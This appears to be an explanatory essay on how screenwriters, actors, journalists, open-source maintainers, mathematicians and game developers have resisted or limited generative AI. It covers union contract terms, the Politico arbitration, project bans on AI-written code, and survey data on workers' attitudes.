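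The terms are in Article 72 of the agreement, which WGA (2023) published in full. Under its opening definition, AI is not a person, so it is not a "writer" and its output is not "literary material", the contract's name for the scripts and stories that earn pay and credit.

This definition affects how much a writer earns. Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a new screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without it, a studio could have a chatbot produce a draft, hire a writer to "rewrite" it and save $60,000. Under Article 72, the studio must pay the writer the full screenplay fee, plus a supplement for starting without assigned material. The AI draft does not count as source material when credits are decided. The writer also stays eligible for separated rights, which give the originator of a story a claim to benefits such as sequel payments. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise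 her script, it can pay the rewrite fee, because a person wrote the earlier version.

| Subject | What Article 72 forbids | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay and credit | Paying or crediting a writer less because she started from an unpublished AI draft | Giving her an AI draft and telling her to base a script on it |
| Compelled use | Making a writer use a program that generates script material, as a condition of employment | Making her use software that writes nothing, such as a plagiarism checker |
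| Disclosure | Giving her AI text as the basis for a script without telling her | Telling audiences nothing about AI |
| The writer's own use | Using AI without the company's consent | Using it with consent, for normal pay and credit |
| Training AI on scripts | Nothing | Writers and the WGA can still argue that it infringes their rights |

The protection for pay and credit covers only AI text that nobody has published or exploited. A studio might therefore publish an AI-written story first and then hire someone to adapt it as if it were a novel. The companies promised not to publish AI material for the purpose of evading the clause, but the union would have to prove that purpose.

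Article 72 also limits the duty to disclose. The duty applies when a company tells a writer to use AI-generated material as the basis for her script, so an AI-written summary that a producer hands over as background might not count. The Guild describes the duty more broadly on its *Know Your Rights* page, where it tells members that a company must disclose any AI-generated material it gives them.

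The contract also requires writers to get the company's permission to use AI, so a screenwriter who hides her use is breaking it. Studios had their own reason to want this rule, because AI text could weaken their copyright in a script. That shared interest may have made a deal easier to reach.

In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, John Rogers, a member of the Guild's board, explained why the union had left room for voluntary use of AI. He said that every writer he knew loathed AI, but that some future use might come to count as research. Article 72 doesn't stop a studio from ordering fewer scripts, so it does more to protect the pay of writers who get work than to protect the number of jobs.

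### What writers and actors changed in 2026

The writers' next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps the 2023 terms and adds one on AI training. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The company does not need the writers' consent and does not have to pay them.

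That is a small gain on a subject writers care a lot about, and The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary fairly light on AI. The union had other priorities, including its health fund, which fewer jobs and rising medical costs had strained. The deal should bring the fund at least $321 million in extra contributions. The Guild has taken the argument about AI training to court instead. In October 2026 its western branch joined two briefs supporting the New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

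The Guild still recommends outright refusal in one situation. It tells writers not to let anyone use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, because a transcript would give the studio written material for free.

Actors face two threats from generative AI, which studios can use to copy a real actor or invent one. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated new contract terms on both, and Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of the votes cast were in favour. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. ATA (2026), an association of talent agents, summarised its terms.

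A "synthetic" is a realistic AI-generated character that nobody could recognise as a particular person. The previous contract required studios to notify the union and bargain before using one. Studios now also accept a principle that strongly favours human performers, and state that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, beyond what a digital copy of a real actor could bring. The summary does not define that value, so an arbitrator may have to. Lower costs alone would presumably not be enough, because the value must be to the film.

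The size of the penalty may matter more than the principle behind the rule. If an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic performer costs $5,000, a studio saves $45,000 by breaking the rule. If damages were capped at the actor's fee, violations would still save money on average unless the union caught at least nine in ten. The new contract lets the union seek damages above that fee. If an arbitrator would award $200,000, breaking the rule would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeded 22.5%.

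For copies of real actors, the contract changes several conditions:

- From July 2027, a studio needs an actor's consent to use her digital replica to dub her performance into another language.
- A studio can still alter a performance without fresh consent if it keeps to what the actor performed or to the script. But "script" now means one that she received by the last day she filmed the scene.
- If the replica is one the studio did not make, such as one the actor supplies herself, she must get at least the daily minimum rate for its use.
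- During a strike, a studio cannot use a replica where its use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The strike clause protects the actors' bargaining power, since a strike would cost studios far less if they could keep filming with digital copies of the strikers. The clause on training is about as weak as the writers'. It requires notice and discussion when a studio is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for a publicly available AI system. A studio that trains a model for its own use does not seem to have to give notice.

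### Politico's two AI products

Journalists at Politico and E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

The union argued that Politico had ignored these terms with two products. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and Report-Builder generated policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers. The union began filing grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025.

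According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had run the Live Summaries prominently on its home page without human editing and had not corrected their errors. Report-Builder's reports cited journalists' work but misinterpreted some of it, and no editor checked them. The arbitrator concluded that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". In May 2026, after months of talks, Politico agreed to close Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). Both accounts come from the union that won the case and leave out Politico's defence.

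The word "yet" matters for the next dispute because a more accurate model would weaken the arbitrator's criticism of quality. The company would still owe notice and bargaining however good the tool was. But the contract does not seem to stop it from launching something similar if it gives 60 days' notice, bargains in good faith and has an editor check the output, since good-faith bargaining does not oblige either side to agree. The remedy was also slow, coming 21 months after the first grievance.

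### Rules in open source and mathematics

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have no employer to bargain with over AI, but they decide whose code to accept. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, adopted a rule that presumes such code to be "tainted", meaning its legal origin is in doubt. QEMU, which lets one type of computer imitate another, followed in 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and its maintainers doubted that anyone could do so for the output of a model trained on other people's work.

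These bans have exceptions. QEMU's contributors can use AI for research or debugging if they submit none of its output, and they can ask for an exemption. NetBSD's core team can approve AI-generated code in writing. Gentoo's council said it could reconsider if someone made the case for a tool without the problems it had identified. A model trained only on suitably licensed code could therefore lead to a looser rule without maintainers giving up their principles.

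The bans also save maintainers' time. Suppose an AI agent writes a change in five minutes and a maintainer needs 30 minutes to review it. A volunteer maintainer with five hours a week can review ten such changes, but one contributor could submit 60 in that time. A ban lets maintainers close suspicious submissions without explaining every flaw. But they cannot reliably recognise good AI-written code, so the ban mostly restrains contributors who are honest about their tools.

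The project behind Ghostty, the terminal program that Hashimoto develops with agents, took a milder approach in August 2025 and asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. A maintainer can want such a rule without opposing AI, because knowing how someone wrote the code helps her decide how closely to read it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets both authors and reviewers use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee argued that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the experimental rules for 2027, an author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

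The cap limits how much reviewing one person can demand, public names put authors' reputations at stake, and the video tests whether authors understand their paper. An author could read out an AI-written script, but doing so convincingly is harder than submitting a paper she does not understand. The cap still lets someone who used to submit one paper submit five, and it did not keep the total down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the two previous editions received.

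Other mathematicians have focused on credit. Quanta Magazine reported in its article on authorship that thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. One argument for reserving credit for humans is that an author answers for mistakes, which a program cannot do. The rule leaves mathematicians free to use AI, whereas the Fields medallists' complaint about companies concerns how problems get solved.

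Article 72 also denies AI any credit, but the same principle has different effects in screenwriting and mathematics. A screenwriter who reworks an AI draft counts as the first writer, which the union wanted because credit determines pay. A mathematician who typed in a question and received a complete proof would also be the only person to credit, even if she understood little of it. STOC's video requirement addresses this gap between credit and understanding.

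### Game developers: opinion against use

The Game Developers Conference (GDC) surveys people in the games industry every year. The figures on opinion below come from GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). The figures on use in earlier years come from Ziva, a software vendor that compared three editions of the survey.

| Survey | Say AI has a negative impact on the industry | Say it has a positive impact | Use it for their own work |
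| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 18% | 21% | 31% |
| 2025 | 30% | 13% | 36% |
| 2026 | 52% | 7% | 36% |

Negative opinion nearly tripled in two years while use barely changed. However, GDC advises against comparing 2026 with earlier years because it changed the survey and made more effort to reach marketers, investors and other people outside development. Business staff use AI much more than most other respondents (58% do) and are more likely to see it as good for the industry. Adding such people should have raised use and softened opinion, so the rise in hostility is probably real unless new wording caused it. Use among developers may even have fallen while the overall rate stayed stable, since only 30% of people at game studios used AI in 2026.

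The written answers show that some critics of AI use it, but the totals don't show how many. With 52% negative about AI and 64% not using it, the totals alone would allow every critic to be a non-user. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote: "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." A marketing manager in Canada who speaks out against AI admitted to testing ideas on ChatGPT, and called this hypocritical. A game designer in California tells nobody about using AI, for fear of a backlash.

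Some non-users had no choice either, because 16% of respondents worked at companies that allow no AI tools. But GDC also found that many refused on principle. About 30% of more than 1,600 written answers opposed using AI in any capacity, according to a sentiment analysis GDC ran with its own AI tool. The main objections were the source of the training data, energy use and the risk to jobs.

People who use AI mostly keep it away from what players see. Of these users, 81% used it for research or brainstorming, 19% to generate assets such as images (about 7% of all respondents), and 5% for features that players interact with (about 2% of all respondents). One solo developer in Washington State uses AI because of limited funds but refuses to put its output in the game.

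GDC's survey did not follow individuals or test their knowledge of generative AI, so it cannot support GDC's suggestion that the more people in games know about the technology, the less they like it. Layoffs may be a better explanation for their dislike. In the two years before the survey, 28% of respondents had been laid off, and some blamed AI for the cuts. Nearly half of those laid off had not found new work.

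### "Is Resistance Futile?" and the next year's interns

In *Is Resistance Futile?*, Boucher, Smith and Telliel studied people starting careers in games. They looked at a training programme in Massachusetts where about 25 interns make mobile games in teams each summer. In 2023, a researcher spent much of the summer with the interns and conducted 20 short interviews.

The interns strongly resisted AI and found that it did little to improve the quality or speed of their work. None of the published games contained AI-generated art, though programmers were becoming more open to GitHub Copilot and some artists hoped for tools that would assist them without replacing them. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) summarises the research as showing that commitments to fellow developers and the future of the profession mattered to the interns as much as practical problems did.

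A year later the resistance seemed to have gone, but the interns were different people. Boucher, Chen and colleagues reported in *Examining the Trajectory of Early Professionals' use of Generative AI* that every team in 2024 used AI, and that many of the published games contained AI-generated art. The 2023 interns came mainly from American colleges, and the 2024 interns from universities in the United Arab Emirates. The 2024 group had less experience, and nearly half had never made a game. It also had only two or three trained artists in total, while the 2023 group had two or three in each of its six teams.

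The number of artists could account for much of the change by itself. If artists always refused AI and everyone else always used it, a group of 25 people would have 10 users (40%) if 15 were artists and 22 users (88%) if three were, without anyone changing their mind. The few artists in 2024 objected in much the same way as those in 2023. One refused to change some artwork, and the team's producer used an AI-generated placeholder until the day before the launch.

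Both groups spoke more freely about AI in private than in team meetings. Boucher and colleagues present the comparison as preparation for a larger study and do not claim to know which difference mattered most. They sympathise with the artists, whose resistance they regard as a defence against unethical uses of AI.

### Is it about power?

*Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses Glassdoor's analysis of what workers said about AI when reviewing their employers on its website. Insurance claims adjusters were the most negative, at 98%, ahead of any creative occupation. Teachers, writers, accountants, customer service staff and IT workers also wrote about AI mostly in negative terms. Directors and more senior managers were the most positive, and sales managers, product managers, recruiters and software engineers also leaned positive.

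Across all occupations, 53% of the reviews that mentioned AI in 2026 were negative about it and 43% were positive. In 2019, before ChatGPT, 81% were positive, but those reviewers were probably describing a different technology. The most common complaint was fear of replacement (20%), followed by resentment of tools forced on staff (14%) and a belief that the company was neglecting its main business for AI (13%). Not every negative review came from an opponent of AI, since 9% of the complaints were that the company was moving too slowly on it.

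Merchant, a journalist who writes about technology and labour, thinks that people's feelings about AI at work depend mainly on how much power they have. He argues that people need a say in when to use it, and enough security not to fear replacement or surveillance, if they are to like it. He says managers can use AI to write a memo without much risk, while an accountant has to answer for the AI's mistakes. GDC's figures fit his argument. Upper managers in the games industry used AI more than staff lower down (47% against 29%), and executives were more likely to think it good for the industry.

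However, Gallup points out that AI suits leaders' daily tasks better, so they might like it more even if they had no more power than anyone else. Software engineers, who are positive about AI without being managers, fit this explanation better than Merchant's, although many of them also have a lot of freedom in how they work. Comparing people who do the same tasks with different amounts of control, such as employed and self-employed accountants, would help separate the two explanations.

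Some people with plenty of power still object to AI. The owner of an established game studio in Norway told GDC that the company had no use for tools that create assets, because making the game was what gave its staff joy. Twenty-five Fields medallists, who are about as secure as academics can be, signed the declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems. Screenwriters won the right to refuse AI, yet according to Rogers the profession still loathed it. Merchant's reading explains resentment of mandates, surveillance and job cuts well, but it explains less well why people object to how companies trained the models or want to do the work themselves.

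### What occupations with lasting refusal have in common

Refusal seems to last longest where workers think AI was built from their work without permission, and where the work is a form of personal expression. Better AI-generated pictures do not resolve either objection. Visual artists are the clearest case. Most of the visual artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed never used AI in their work, and 64% of game artists in GDC's survey viewed AI negatively, making them one of the most hostile groups.

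Professionals can more easily keep refusing AI when their customers care who made the work. The comics artist's clients came partly because the artist refused to use AI, and game studios may fear losing players if they use AI art. But customers can reward refusal only if they can tell which work was made without AI. Research cited in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* found that developers describe their AI use to players very inconsistently, which makes it harder for a studio to benefit from avoiding AI.

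Bargaining power helps determine what workers get for objecting, though it does not seem to determine whether they object. Screenwriters and freelance illustrators have similar complaints about AI training, but screenwriters can strike and have a contract that protects their pay, while illustrators can mostly only decline the work. Game developers are closer to the illustrators for now. GDC reports that 82% of US respondents support unionisation, but only 10% of respondents belong to an industry-wide union and 2% to a company one.

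Several occupations do not fit this pattern. AI companies also trained their models on programmers' code, often without asking, yet most programmers use the tools and view them favourably. Many had already published their code for others to reuse, which may make the training feel less like theft. Translators also work with other people's words and their own style, but many adopted AI because agencies had been paying for corrected machine drafts for years. Independent game developers are divided. Some see AI as a way to make games they could not otherwise afford, including a solo developer in Germany who told GDC that not making the game at all would be worse.

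Claims adjusters fit this pattern least well. They have no audience that prizes human authorship, and it is hard to see what they would have to consent to. Their hostility suggests that fear of replacement, or having to answer for a machine's decisions, can by itself turn workers against AI. Glassdoor reviews only record what people write about AI, so they don't show whether adjusters refuse to use it.

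In GDC's survey, 59% of game programmers thought AI was bad for their industry, while 62% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey viewed AI tools favourably. The questions differ, and a programmer could like her coding agent and still think AI is harming games. But game programmers also work beside artists who may lose their jobs to AI, unlike most programmers at banks or insurance companies.
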